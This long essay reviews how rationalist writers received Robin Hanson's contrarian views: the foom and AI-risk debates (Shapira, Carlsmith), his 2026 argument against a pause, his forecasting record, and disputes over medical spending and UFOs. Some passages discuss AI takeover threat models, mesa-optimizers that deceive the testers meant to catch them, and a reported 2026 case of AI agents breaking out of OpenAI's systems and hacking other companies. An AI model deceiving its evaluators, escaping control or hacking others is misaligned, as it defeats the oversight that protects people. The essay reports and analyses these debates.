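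A reader in the same discussion questioned Hanson's claim that large parts of the world grew together in past revolutions. The reader estimated that humans began as a few thousand individuals in East Africa, farming with at most a million people in Mesopotamia, and industry with a few million in Britain. In each case the newcomers largely displaced everyone else. This history shows that a small group can take over, but the takeovers took generations at least, so they give little support to the idea that foom would be sudden.

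Shapira clearly rejected Hanson's views on AI on their merits, though he credited Hanson on some points. His phrase "one weird exception" sounds very like the claim under test, that rationalists respect Hanson and discount what he says about AI, but he did not mark Hanson down for being a contrarian. He noticed that hardly anyone else defends optimism about AI with Hanson's arguments, and did not count this against the arguments. He also gave Hanson's summary of foom a passing grade on the "ideological Turing test", which asks whether someone can state a view as its believers would.

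Shapira later debated Hanson for two hours. He said he had prepared by reading nearly everything Hanson had written about AI doom, listening to his interviews, and practicing stating Hanson's position. Afterward he spent five hours reviewing the recording. He explained that most of his guests have a few loosely connected beliefs and have to improvise, while Hanson had studies and supporting claims ready for each question. Although a podcast host gains from a well-known guest, and Shapira hoped the episode would be the authoritative sequel to the 2008 debate, he studied Hanson's arguments closely.

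Other readers wanted Hanson to address the field's concepts. One asked him to acknowledge a list of them, including the mesa-optimizer, a system that acquires a goal during training that may differ from the one its trainers intended. Hanson answered that he thought he understood these ideas, but that the reader seemed to want him "to take a public test" on matters that might not bear on his argument. Another reader explained why mesa-optimizers did bear on it. Since Hanson relied on testing to catch dangerous systems, this reader reasoned, he must believe either that training seldom produces deceptive goals or that testers can easily find them, but the reader couldn't tell which. The request was reasonable, because someone who expects testing to work should say why it would work on a system that is trying to pass. It resembles Kokotajlo's complaint of the year before.

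### Fear of AI as a kind of prejudice

Six weeks later, on April 14, Hanson wrote for a much wider audience in Quillette. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) appeared after thousands of people had signed a petition for a six-month halt to AI research. He began by arguing that frightened people often unite against the source of their fear by calling it dangerously different, a habit he called "othering". Most people now disapprove of othering humans or even animals, he wrote, but othering AIs was becoming respectable. He blamed this partly on prejudice, since some people "recoil from the very idea of a metal mind", and partly on a fear of change that grows when we lack knowledge.

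Hanson had already argued in a 2012 comment that the worries in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, depended little on how artificial our descendants turn out to be. He reported in a companion post of April 2023, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, that most people who answered his questions worried far more about AIs with bad values than about humans with bad values. They assumed that any future humans would share much more of what they care about than AIs would, and he thought they could say little about why.

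This is the kind of theory of bias Hanson had once warned against, but part of it can be tested. If it is right, people who recoil from metal minds should also recoil from emulated human brains, which run on the same hardware. If people who dread AI are comfortable with emulations, they are reacting to something else, such as the mind's goals.

Most of the essay does not depend on the diagnosis. Hanson considered a violent revolution in which AIs kill or rob people, and noted that any group that thinks it is briefly the strongest could try this. For example, working adults could kill retirees and take their savings. Some people say that kindness stops working adults from doing so and that AIs might have none. Hanson answered that economists mostly credit legal punishment and social disapproval, and that whoever starts a revolution has to fear becoming a victim of the next one.

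The example of retirees is weaker than it looks. Workers expect to grow old, so they have a selfish reason to protect pensioners, but no AI expects to become human. An AI would respect human property out of self-interest only if it believed that robbing humans would make other AIs more likely to rob it, and Hanson doesn't show that AIs would believe this.

To prevent a revolt, he also advised against enslaving AIs that could resent it. He argued that leaving them free would cost little, because competition among easily copied workers would push their wages close to subsistence. For people who might suddenly lose their jobs, he suggested insurance backed by a worldwide portfolio of assets that AIs need, such as hardware, energy and land, which should gain value if those jobs were lost.

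LessWrong readers criticized this essay more harshly than the March post. In the discussion under *Linkpost: What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), one objected to Hanson's statement that firms and their customers roughly choose the values of their AIs, arguing that current methods don't let anyone choose them. Another replied that GPT-4 was clearly better behaved than the raw model it came from. A third wrote "Did not expect to see such strawmanning from Hanson" and drafted a fairer version of the paragraph in question. A fourth told Hanson that he must have heard the arguments against waiting, and was puzzled that he had left them out. These readers were disappointed because they thought of Hanson as someone who usually did better, not as a professional contrarian.

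At the end of the essay, Hanson put the probability of foom at "much less than one percent" because it combines several rare things. Shapira later counted seven such assumptions. If each is 50 percent likely and they are independent, the chance that all seven hold is about 0.8 percent. Shapira objected that they are not independent. If an AI has improved enormously in a short time and has bad goals, its owners' monitoring has probably already failed somewhere. If, for illustration, the first two assumptions are each 50 percent likely and the other five each rise to 80 percent once those two hold, the total is about 8 percent, ten times as high. A LessWrong reader also pointed out that Hanson didn't need to include a radical change of goals during the growth spurt, because the goals could have been wrong from the start. Both corrections raise the estimate but don't establish how high it should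 be.

### Joe Carlsmith's answer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote the longest answer to the charge of prejudice in January 2024. *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?* (Carlsmith, 2024) quotes the charge at its harshest. Hanson had written that "hate" and "intolerance" were not too strong as words for the attitude, and that his best single explanation for disagreement about AI risk was that some people "other" the AIs more.

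Carlsmith first addressed what he considered basic misunderstandings. Yudkowsky and people who share his fears are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel, and they don't object to minds made of silicon. This is strong evidence against an aversion to artificial minds, at least among the people who developed the case for AI risk. Some differences are also good reasons to be afraid. If Bob, unlike you, likes to murder people and is about to gain a lot of power, fearing him is not bigotry. Carlsmith added that people who condemn racism usually appeal to something all humans share, so even tolerance involves drawing a line somewhere.

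Carlsmith then reconstructed the accusation as an argument in three steps. First, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to commit murder, seize property and overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Second, neither belief is true. Third, the extra fear is therefore arbitrary favoritism toward one's own group. Carlsmith said the second step was the one that mattered, and he found two defenses of it in Hanson's writing.

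One of Hanson's arguments is that AIs will resemble us more than the worriers expect, because people will design them for roles that humans now fill, and because law and social pressure will restrain them. Carlsmith thought this "under-argued". A system trained to do a human job doesn't necessarily come to care about what humans care about. And if AIs hold most of the physical power, the law may stop restraining them, because someone has to be able to enforce it. The example of workers and the retired has the same gap.

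The other defense is that future humans will resemble us less than we assume. Human values have changed greatly since ancient Greece, and Hanson attributes this mainly to competition and to economic and social change, and only slightly to careful reflection. He expects values to keep changing with or without AI. On this view, people who fear AIs for their strange values should fear their own descendants just as much.

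Carlsmith took this defense more seriously. He suspected that Hanson overestimated how horrified the Greeks would be by modern values after time to reflect, but he supposed that Hanson was right and asked what would follow. If human values will drift until our descendants build a world we would find worthless even on full reflection, the natural conclusion is that somebody should steer the drift. Hanson had offered his premise as a reason for less control over the future, but it seems to support more control.

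Hanson could reply that we are glad the Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith answered that almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. Beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be just as glad that nobody had prevented them. A better test is whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad they had left us alone. Many philosophers would say yes, because Aristotle could in principle learn why slavery is wrong and be pleased that later people abolished it. But Hanson can't say this, since he denies that reason had much to do with the change.

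This is the strongest objection anyone has made to Hanson's argument about descendants. Hanson could still say, as he did in 2026, that attempts to control later generations do more damage than drift does. That is a claim about politics and history.

Even after raising these objections, Carlsmith felt uneasy about trying to dictate what later beings will value, and he thought Hanson was right that the same unease should apply to AIs. In a footnote, he said that the way people train AI raises much more serious worries about brainwashing than creating a mind from scratch would. He opened the next essay in his series by saying that parts of Hanson's critique were "uncompelling and implausible" but that Hanson was pointing at "a real discomfort". He then developed that discomfort using Yudkowsky's own ideas.

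Hanson had accused the worriers of hatred, and of wanting to control AIs through genocide, slavery, lobotomy or mind control. Carlsmith called this wording "extra charged", said he didn't know where the genocide came from, and set it aside to examine whether the accusation's premises were true. He stated Hanson's case more carefully than Hanson had. But he used most of his space on the ethics of shaping the future. He gave only a short paragraph to whether AIs will in fact be dangerous, and said he would not go into it much.

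One reader thought he had also missed that AIs may not act as one group, a point Hanson had made to Kokotajlo in 2022. The reader wrote that clever people could probably defeat everybody else in a fight, but they don't think of themselves as a side and have no common interest in trying. Another reader replied that division among AIs helps only if many of them are reliably on our side.

### The 2026 post against a pause

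By mid-2026 the dispute had moved on to whether governments should pause AI research, and Hanson argued against a pause on his blog. He wrote that nearly all of the many huge changes of the last few centuries were unprecedented in some way, so opponents could always cite that as a reason for an exception. Opponents had often blocked a change in some region, and he thought those regions had on average done badly as a result. He therefore wanted concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually harmful compared with those past changes.

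He accepted few of the usual reasons. He did not believe that AIs would merge into a single agent. He also did not see them as an alien species, since people make them by distilling human writing and they are inheriting human values, including some respect for ancestors. He called them our descendants and said we should expect them to disagree with us and to win conflicts with us. He was willing to make modest use of liability law against the worst outcomes. He thought a pause was more dangerous, because a committee able to enforce one worldwide would need frightening powers, and such bodies have typically blocked changes indefinitely. He also thought people would learn little during a pause, since they learn about AI mostly by using it.

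Readers of Hanson's blog answered the post in the comments, but it does not seem to have drawn an essay like Shapira's or Carlsmith's. Two of the comments made good points. One reader noted that Hanson's evidence came from regions that held back, which look bad compared with neighbors that went ahead. A global pause would leave no such neighbor, so the record is weaker evidence of what the world would lose by pausing. Another pointed out that the record is biased, because opponents of a change often win when they are right, and nobody sees the disaster they prevented. The changes that went ahead will therefore look safer than proposed changes as a whole.

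Hanson replied to some of the others. Asked for a change that opponents had blocked indefinitely, he named nuclear energy. A reader listed the reactors now operating, including 94 in the United States and 63 in China, and Hanson answered that the potential had been vastly larger. That is a fair point about how much was lost, but his argument against a pause was about technologies that opponents had stopped, and they only slowed nuclear energy. When another reader said that evolution is full of descendants who wiped out their ancestors, he replied that this did not make such an outcome something to expect, by which he meant more than 50 percent likely. Someone who wants a pause can accept that definition and still think that a 20 percent chance is far too high.

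One reader remarked that this was the second recent post in which Hanson seemed to have changed his mind about timing, since he used to think human-level AI was decades if not centuries away. Hanson answered, "I said nothing about timescales here." He was right about the post, but he did not say what he now expected. Another reader asked whether he still thought human-level AI would take about a century.

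### His forecasts as a reason to discount him

The question matters because people might discount Hanson for a reason other than his contrarianism. Someone who has been badly wrong about when AI would arrive deserves less trust on that subject, contrarian or not.

When AI Impacts interviewed Hanson in 2019, he based his estimate of at least a century until human-level AI on work he had done in 2012. He had asked experienced researchers how far their own parts of the field had come toward human abilities, then extrapolated, assuming that progress would continue at a similar rate. He distrusted surveys of AI researchers, which usually produced answers of 40 or 50 years. The answers were roughly twice as long when surveyors asked when most people would lose their jobs, even though a machine that does everything more cheaply should quickly take those jobs. He thought people become overconfident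 when they consider a distant subject in the abstract, and that veterans who had seen many hard problems were better judges.

Hanson's timeline of a century now looks far too long. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that by September 2026 AI agents were automating software work that takes people hours, and had broken out of OpenAI's systems and hacked other companies. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why Don't People Take the AI Prophets of Doom More Seriously?* that in November the AI Futures Project forecast that an AI able to match the employees of an AI laboratory would arrive in 2027.

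Some critics held the forecast against Hanson. Shapira observed that he was content to predict a century when most experts were predicting 5 to 20 years, and attributed the estimate to his measure, the number of jobs machines had taken over. Shapira looked instead at how many kinds of task machines could do and how well. Job figures are hard to fake, but they lag behind what machines can do because firms take time to adopt new technology, so they give a late warning.

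A bad forecast should count mainly against the conclusions that depend on it. In Hanson's case, that is his advice to wait, more than his argument against foom. But in a March 2023 note, he treated skill at designing and testing AI systems as a condition for foom, and the AI Futures Project expects AIs to have that skill in 2027.

Hanson's record on how AI would develop is better. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a LessWrong post, scored the predictions that both men made in passing during their debate. To avoid cherry-picking, its author used only MIRI's book of the debate. He included only predictions on which strong evidence had since come in, and preferred those affirmed more than once in the text. The post scored each prediction by which man's readers would have been more surprised by what happened. The author considered five of them fairly easy to judge.

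| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or emulated brains? | AI | Emulations, slightly more likely | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become standard | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one project help others? | Seldom | Usually | Hanson |
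| What drives progress? | Mainly better algorithms | Mainly computing power and accumulated content | Hanson |

The author considered the last of these the most important. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. The advances that began in 2012 came instead from running neural networks on far more powerful hardware. From 2012 to 2020, the computing used in the largest projects doubled about every six months.

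Other predictions were too vague to settle. Hanson had stressed how much an AI would need people's accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky thought this was refuted by AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go in 2017 without studying any human games. But GPT-4, a much more general system, learned from a large share of everything people have written. The author gave Hanson a slight edge if systems like GPT-4 turn out to matter more than those like AlphaGo Zero.

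He concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, and that reasonable readers could put the result anywhere from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. He credited Hanson's practice of relying on economic ideas with a record of successful predictions. Five questions are a small sample, and the evidence stops in 2023. But Hanson's three wins were on whether one project could leave the others behind, the main point of his dispute with Yudkowsky. His losses were on which kind of machine would arrive first. Readers who discount his case against foom because of his record would have to explain why those three wins don't count.

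When LessWrong members later reviewed the post, one thought its author had misread the current evidence in several places. Another suggested that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than forecasting if people still argue about whether it came true. People also misremember what the two men predicted. Yudkowsky has said that he argued in the debate for something like the simple, general systems that followed, but the post's author searched the debate's text and could not find the claim. In the comments on *AI Risk, Again*, a reader cited the writer Gwern's charge that Hanson had denied larger neural networks would keep improving. Hanson replied that Gwern had not quoted him and that he did not recall saying it.

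## Medicine and UFOs: what happened when his other contrarian claims were checked

Readers deciding how far to trust Hanson on AI can look at his unpopular claims on other subjects as well as his forecasts. In 2009 Yudkowsky recommended judging contrarians partly this way, and he counted Hanson's work on medical spending in Hanson's favor. In 2024 the same work helped persuade a LessWrong writer to stop trusting contrarians in general. By then Hanson had also begun to argue that some UFOs might be alien visitors, though he knew the subject could make people respect him less.

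### The claim about medicine

In 2007 Hanson proposed in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, that Americans cut their medical spending in half. He meant cutting marginal medicine, the care that some patients get but similar patients don't, because they have worse insurance or their local doctors do less. His most exact statement of the claim, in *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness* (2024), is that marginal medicine's total effect on health is typically small and worth little compared with its cost, but not zero. In *The Elephant in the Brain*, he and Simler ask whether $7,000 of medicine a year makes people healthier than $5,000. They accept that vaccines, emergency medicine and the care of newborns save many lives. The average effect of extra care can be close to zero even if some of it works very well, because some of it does harm.

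In *Half Right* (Cato Unbound, 2007), Dana Goldman replied that Hanson was only partly right. Goldman agreed that people overrate medicine, and credited better nutrition, better sanitation and less smoking with much of the fall in death rates over the last century. Eight days later, in *Still Seeking Specific Critiques* (Cato Unbound, 2007), Hanson asked his critics to explain exactly why large studies of medicine were misleading, for example by naming the factors researchers had failed to control for.

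Hanson distrusts studies of single treatments because researchers can try many analyses and publish the one that shows an effect. He also thinks hidden differences may distort comparisons between regions. He therefore relies mainly on experiments that randomly assigned some people to cheaper care.

In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment of the 1970s, researchers randomly assigned about 7,700 Americans to one of five insurance plans for three to five years. The most generous plan paid for everything, while the least generous covered very little until a family had spent $1,000 of its own, about $5,000 in today's money. By Hanson's account, people with cheaper care used 30 to 40 percent more of it and ended up no healthier. In *Contra Hanson On Medical Effectiveness* (2024), a long critique of Hanson's argument, Alexander counted ten outcomes in the paper he read, of which only vision and blood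 pressure improved. Hanson accepts the vision result, since insurance paid for glasses, but attributes the blood pressure result to luck. That result had a p-value of 0.03, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up 3 percent of the time if insurance had no effect. Hanson was using a book that reports up to 30 outcomes, and with 30 independent tests, the chance of at least one such result by luck is about 60 percent.

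In 2008 Oregon could offer Medicaid, the public insurance for poor Americans, to only some of the people who applied, so it held a lottery. Hanson reports that 8,700 of 35,200 eligible people had Medicaid over two years. According to Alexander, the insured group took 2.4 medicines a day, compared with 1.8 for the rest. They were also more likely to call their health at least good (68 percent versus 55) and less likely to be depressed (25 percent versus 33). But their blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar did not measurably improve, and about two-thirds of the gain in self-rated health appeared before they had time to use the insurance.

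### Alexander's critique

Alexander wrote that he had gone fifteen years without responding to Hanson's argument because it seemed harsh to use his large blog against "one contrarian who nobody else listens to". When he learned that Caplan also took the argument seriously, he joked that beating up on two such contrarians was a great use of a platform.

Nothing in the disputes over AI comes as close to a leading rationalist admitting that he had ignored Hanson for being a contrarian. It is partly a joke, and Alexander's stated reason was that the view had no other followers, not that Hanson was unreliable. Still, a view that people associate with one eccentric person can go unanswered for years whether or not it is true. Alexander answered this one at length as soon as he heard that somebody else believed it.

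He began with how people fare after they fall ill, since better food and sanitation can't easily explain improvements there. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell from 20 percent in 1995 to 12.4 percent in 2015, although the patients in the study were on average 2.7 years older by the end. Hanson replied that some kinds of extra care could well be useful, and that many specialists attribute part of such gains to earlier screening and a healthier population.

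Alexander's main argument was about statistical power, a study's ability to detect an effect that exists. Better insurance improves health only if patients see doctors more often, doctors find and treat more illness, and the treatment works. Each step excludes some patients, so even a good drug will barely change the average health of everyone who received insurance.

In Oregon, about 17.5 percent of the insured group took diabetes drugs, against 12.5 percent of the rest. These drugs typically lower HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, by about one percentage point. If an extra 5 percent of the group got that benefit, the group's average would fall by 0.05 points. The researchers could estimate the difference only to within about 0.1 points, so they could not have distinguished this drop from no effect, even if the drugs worked as doctors expect.

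That calculation answers anyone who cites Oregon to show that diabetes drugs are useless, but it is a weaker objection to what Hanson says he believes. An average improvement of 0.05 points is small, and the experiment was too small to measure the costs and benefits that determine whether it is worth the money. RAND's researchers faced the same question about blood pressure. They estimated that free care would prevent about 11 deaths within five years among every 1,000 fifty-year-old men at elevated risk, and concluded that this alone did not justify free care for all adults. Alexander thought he might pay a few hundred dollars a year for such a benefit. He also doubted that the improvement in blood pressure was due to luck, because it was three times as large among people with high blood pressure, and those with good insurance were 20 percentage points more likely to get treatment for the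 condition.

He put more weight on a larger, accidental experiment. In 2017 the US tax agency planned to write to 4.5 million people it had fined for having no health insurance, but it ran out of money after sending letters to 3.9 million of them, chosen at random. Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin found about one fewer death for every 1,648 recipients aged 45 to 64, with a p-value of 0.01.

Hanson objected that this depended on the age range. The p-values for the five other ranges the researchers tried ran from 0.044 to 0.319. He also compounded their preferred estimate, a 10.1 percent fall in mortality for each month of insurance, and found that it would make fully insured people 13 times less likely to die over two years, an effect so large that somebody would surely have noticed it.

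Jacob Goldin answered in an email that Alexander published in *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*. He said the team had chosen the age range that gave it the best chance of detecting an effect, since younger people rarely die and the letters persuaded fewer of them to buy insurance. He did not expect later months of insurance to have the same effect as the first few, so Hanson could not simply multiply the early effect. As a check, the team had randomly reassigned people to groups 1,000 times, and almost none of the reassignments produced a difference as large as the real one. But Goldin considered the study strong evidence that insurance saves lives and weak evidence about how many, which is what Hanson's claim is about.

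### What Hanson had meant

Hanson first complained that Alexander had attacked a claim he never made. Alexander had written that Hanson more or less believes "medicine doesn't work". Hanson pointed out that if he believed this, he would have proposed cutting all medicine. He had argued with Cowen years earlier over the words "Medicine Useless" on his web page, for much the same reason.

In *Response to Hanson On Health Care*, Alexander apologized but said he could not reconcile several of Hanson's statements, which he quoted. Hanson had written that antibiotics did not do much to reduce death rates, and that doctors don't seem to see a difference between common and marginal care. When some economists wanted to identify the useful treatments before cutting anything, Hanson had compared them to a monkey that hunters can trap because it won't let go of a nut. Alexander also showed that other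 readers had understood Hanson to say that medicine is useless.

He then asked how anyone was supposed to act on Hanson's advice. Specialists had recommended a $300 helmet to correct the shape of his baby son's head. If a normal head was worth $30,000 to him, a 1 percent chance that the helmet worked would justify the price, and he didn't see how the RAND experiment could help him decide. He offered Hanson three options:

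1. Nobody can tell good treatments from bad, but the average one is worth having. People should then keep the medicine they have.
2. Nobody can tell, and the average one is not worth its cost. People should then doubt antibiotics and cancer treatment as much as anything else.
3. People can tell, and should drop the bad ones. Most doctors already agree with this.

Hanson chose the third in *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine*, adding that standard medical opinion doesn't identify enough marginal care to cut spending in half. He suggested that patients ask how reviewers at Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, rate a treatment, whether low-spending regions use it, whether small hospitals use it, how strongly their doctor recommends it, and whether they would pay for it themselves. The first question seems at odds with his distrust of clinical trials, since Cochrane's reviewers rely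 on them.

On May 10, about two weeks after his first post, Alexander wrote that he "basically" agreed. He apologized for being suspicious and called Hanson's position reasonable and not far from his own, except on the insurance studies. *Medical Roundup 3*, a LessWrong post, reported the correction, and its summary describes Alexander as "believing" he was responding to Hanson.

Hanson and Alexander never settled what the experiments show. In the Indian state of Karnataka, researchers offered free or cheap hospital insurance to half of 52,300 people for three and a half years. They tracked 82 outcomes and found only three significant effects after correcting for the number of tests. Hanson thought this was telling because use of insurance was 74 percent higher in the free-insurance group after 18 months. Alexander answered that the researchers could find a significant increase only by counting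 spillovers to other people in the same villages. Even on Hanson's figures, the extra use was modest, at 13.5 percent a year instead of 7.7. If every extra user had gained the enormous benefit of a full standard deviation of health, the group's average would have risen by about 0.06 of a standard deviation, and the researchers could not rule out effects of about 0.1.

Goldin also sent Alexander a study that counts against Hanson's fifth question. Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, in effect gives 65-year-olds a drug budget that depends on their birth month. Mortality was 13.9 percent higher for each $100 less in the monthly budget, and the patients most likely to have a heart attack cut back more than others on the drugs that would have helped them most. If patients choose this badly, what they would pay for themselves is a poor guide to which care is marginal.

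Alexander wrote during the exchange that he had "a huge amount of respect for Robin", who had developed or popularized many ideas that still shaped Alexander's thinking. He also read Hanson closely, although fifteen years late.

### A reader who gave up on contrarians

*Losing Faith In Contrarianism* describes how its author gave Hanson's view of medicine significant credence until Alexander's first post appeared, and after reading it would have bet against Hanson at 9 to 1. Its other examples include Caplan's doubts about education, the blogger Alexey Guzey's claim that people overrate sleep, and the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, which the author would have bet on at 2 to 1 six months earlier. It concludes from these cases that contrarians in general deserve less trust.

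One commenter objected that Alexander had probably misrepresented Hanson and advised the author not to change their mind too much before Hanson replied. The same commenter thought Hanson words his view in a way that "reliably leads to misinterpretation". A second commenter answered that many people had taken Hanson to mean that medicine doesn't work, and that Alexander's post was useful to them whatever Hanson intended. The first replied that a bet on whether Hanson is wrong depends on what Hanson believes, and the second conceded that the author would lose the bet as stated. Alexander's apology in May supports both commenters, since the author had lost faith partly because a claim that Hanson disowned had failed.

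Another commenter restated the contrarian claims more modestly. Their version of the medical claim was that some medicine is very useful, some is neutral or harmful, and spending more money often doesn't improve results. This is close to what Hanson says he means. Someone warned that this kind of rewording enables motte-and-bailey arguments, in which a person makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one later.

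Hanson has given readers some reason to suspect him of this. In *Three Kinds of Contrarian*, he wrote that most relevant experts estimate the health value of medicine to be high, while the best theory and evidence indicate otherwise. He again left out the word "marginal". One reader of that post, who had reviewed the whole debate between Hanson and Alexander, mostly sided with Hanson but thought his case would be much stronger if he kept to the point that taxpayers spend too much for doubtful returns.

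A commenter on the LessWrong essay offered a more charitable explanation. The commenter had often proposed narrow technical corrections and felt that listeners tended toward a simpler, more sweeping version. The commenter thought most people forget the narrow point, and those who take away the exaggerated one are more likely to remember it. If so, Hanson could be careful in his books and still become known for a claim he doesn't hold.

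The essay's advice also combines two rules, as one commenter noticed. The author trusts obsessive researchers over popular writers and the mainstream over its critics, but the examples support only the first rule. The two rules lead to the same conclusion about medicine but conflict on AI risk, where Hanson was closer to the common view than the people who had studied the subject longest were. The author does not discuss Hanson's views on AI.

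### One in a thousand

Hanson turned to UFOs in 2021, after he and several co-authors had modeled "grabby" aliens, civilizations that expand fast and visibly change whatever they reach. In *On UFOs-As-Aliens Priors*, a post from that June, he estimated the prior probability that aliens explain the most puzzling sightings, meaning the probability before considering the sightings themselves. He thought most skeptics dismissed the sightings because an alien explanation seemed wildly unlikely in advance, and that his research made him an expert on how unlikely it was.

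The main difficulty is that the universe looks dead. Aliens able to reach Earth have probably existed for millions of years and could have rebuilt the galaxy by now. Hanson therefore needed aliens who are rare, close and restrained, and he described how they might have come about in four steps. Life spread from an earlier planet to the cluster of young stars where the sun formed. A long-lived civilization then arose near one of those sibling stars, well before ours. It forbade its members to colonize space and sent expeditions to stop its siblings from doing so. Finally, its visitors let people glimpse them without making contact. Hanson gave each step at least a 10 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones:

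0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

He regarded this as a minimum because each chance was probably higher, and about 18 percent per step would bring the total to one in 1,000. The copy of the post in *Our Future*, a collection of Hanson's posts that Arjun Panickssery keeps online, has the figure as one in 1,000. The version on Hanson's own site has one in 10,000, and he later gave the two numbers as a range in *Aliens Are Not Crazy Unlikely*.

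He used status to explain the last step. In his account, the visitors want us to give up expansion willingly, so they display their powers to put themselves at the top of our social ladder. They stay silent because we would find something to hate if we knew more about them.

Someone can accept a prior of one in 1,000 and still think that no aliens are here, because reaching even odds would take evidence about 1,000 times as likely under alien visits as under the other explanations. Hanson thought testimony could be that strong, since juries convict people of attempted murder on testimony even though the prior chance that one particular person tried to kill another in a given hour is far below one in 1,000. But jurors already know that people commit murder, which isn't true of alien visits.

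Hanson's reading of the UFO evidence was more startling than his prior. In April 2023 he guessed that at least 1,000 reported sightings were both dramatic and hard to explain. He thought honest error could account for only a modest fraction of them, and scattered hoaxers for few of the rest. An American military conspiracy might explain more, he thought, but was unlikely to have arranged the many sightings in the Soviet Union. He therefore gave substantial weight to the possibility that some sightings were of real devices built by secret groups, on Earth or beyond it.

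Hanson expected the subject of UFOs to hurt him. He likes important questions that others neglect, and he noted in 2021 that a topic's low status is one sign of neglect, so this strategy risks ridicule. He had protected himself by taking up only topics that fitted his existing skills and research, which kept him away from UFOs until he began to study distant aliens. For a while he discussed only what UFOs would imply if they were aliens, but then he felt "shamed" into saying what he thought they were. He also argued that if UFOs were aliens, the hardest thing to explain would be their social behavior, and that almost nobody who studied UFOs was a social theorist.

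### How readers took the UFO posts

Most of the objections were to the argument. One reader of the 2021 post rejected the 10 percent probability for the fourth step. The reader wrote that if we have no idea what aliens want, any particular odd behavior is one of a huge number of possibilities and deserves a very low probability. Hanson's defense was that people often can't explain the behavior of human societies either. That is a reason not to rule out odd alien behavior, but it doesn't justify a probability of one in ten. Readers of a later post complained that he counted the best cases and ignored the times people looked up and saw nothing strange. They also asked why the evidence had not improved now that nearly everyone carries a camera.

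Yudkowsky also rejected the status explanation. *Point by Point Reply to Yudkowsky on UFOs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answered him partly by quoting Hanson's remark about human societies.

Caplan bet $10,000 against Hanson's $10. Hanson's side of the bet is worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of winning above about one in 1,000, so he did not need much confidence to accept it. One commenter on Econlib's *Alien Bet* (2021) thought he should have held out for better odds, because aliens have had 4 billion years in which to move in and the bet covers a tiny part of that time. Caplan had a low opinion of Hanson's claims about aliens but still took him seriously on medicine, which is why Alexander wrote his critique three years later.

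The clearest example of the opposite is the reader on Gelman's blog who gave up on Hanson partly because of his posts about why we see no aliens. Someone who stops reading Hanson also stops reading his writing on AI, though that reader did not mention AI risk.

Hanson compared UFOs with AI on the Future of Life Institute podcast in November 2022. He said that some contrarian claims are better than others, and that the best evidence for UFOs is stronger than the best evidence for ghosts and fairies. Docker, the interviewer, hoped he would at least find very fast AI progress more plausible than UFOs. Hanson said he gave alien UFOs a prior of about one in a thousand and would give fast progress a higher one, "although I'm not sure how much more". Docker then asked how to measure progress in AI.

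Hanson told UFO skeptics who were unwilling to study the sightings in detail to admit that UFOs weren't their topic and defer to others. Yet on the podcast he defended AI skeptics who don't study the details, and he had read little of the recent work on AI risk himself. He could reply that he wants people to defer to careful investigators, as they do to juries, rather than to enthusiasts. But many people who work on AI risk would describe themselves as careful investigators. This inconsistency is a better reason to doubt his judgment about AI than anything he believes about aliens, and nobody in these exchanges brought it up.

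## Which of his ideas were adopted, and how his AI work is cited

Hanson persuaded few people of his views on UFOs, and his dispute with Alexander over medicine ended in partial agreement. But several of his other ideas, above all prediction markets, the Great Filter and signaling, became part of how rationalists ordinarily think. These readers knew his contrarian reputation, so anyone who argues that it led them to discount his views on AI has to explain why it didn't stop them from adopting his other ideas.

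### The ideas that spread

Hanson began working on prediction markets in 1988, according to George Mason University. He helped design the first one inside a company, at the hypertext project Xanadu in 1990, and the first on the web, the Foresight Exchange, which opened in 1994. From 2010 to 2015 he worked on two forecasting markets, DAGGRE and SciCast, for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. These projects show that other people were willing to back his idea, but because Hanson was involved in all of them, they aren't evidence that it spread without him.

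Futarchy, his proposed form of government based on prediction markets, did spread without him. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and traders would bet on how high it would be if a proposed policy passed and if it failed. Bets on whichever case didn't happen would be cancelled. If the traders' bets put the measure at 105 with the policy and 100 without it, the policy would pass. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote an introduction to futarchy in 2014, and people who design organizations that run on blockchains have discussed it since. Cowen doubted that voters' values can be separated from their beliefs and said he would bet against futarchy.

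The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever stops dead matter from developing into a civilization that visibly spreads through space. If a galaxy has a billion suitable planets and no such civilization, the chance that a planet gets through every step, from the first living cell to interstellar travel, is probably not much higher than one in a billion, and at least one step must be very hard. Our future may be safe if the hard steps are behind us, but if they are ahead, most civilizations that reach our stage go no further. Finding simple life that arose independently on another planet would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy.

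Hanson later estimated the filter numerically with his model of grabby aliens. According to his university's page, videos, most of them about this work, have millions of views, including 7.9 million for one. The model dates from about 2021, after the press attacked him over sexual inequality and the Munich group cancelled his talk, so neither episode prevented a new idea of his from reaching a large audience.

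His explanations of people's motives are just as well established. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on Hanson recommends six interviews and articles, three of them about signaling or hidden motives. The page also links to the forum's entries on grabby aliens, the Great Filter, prediction markets, economic growth, marginal charity, whole brain emulation and digital people. It does not link to an entry on AI risk or on how fast AI might take off, although he has written about both since 2008.

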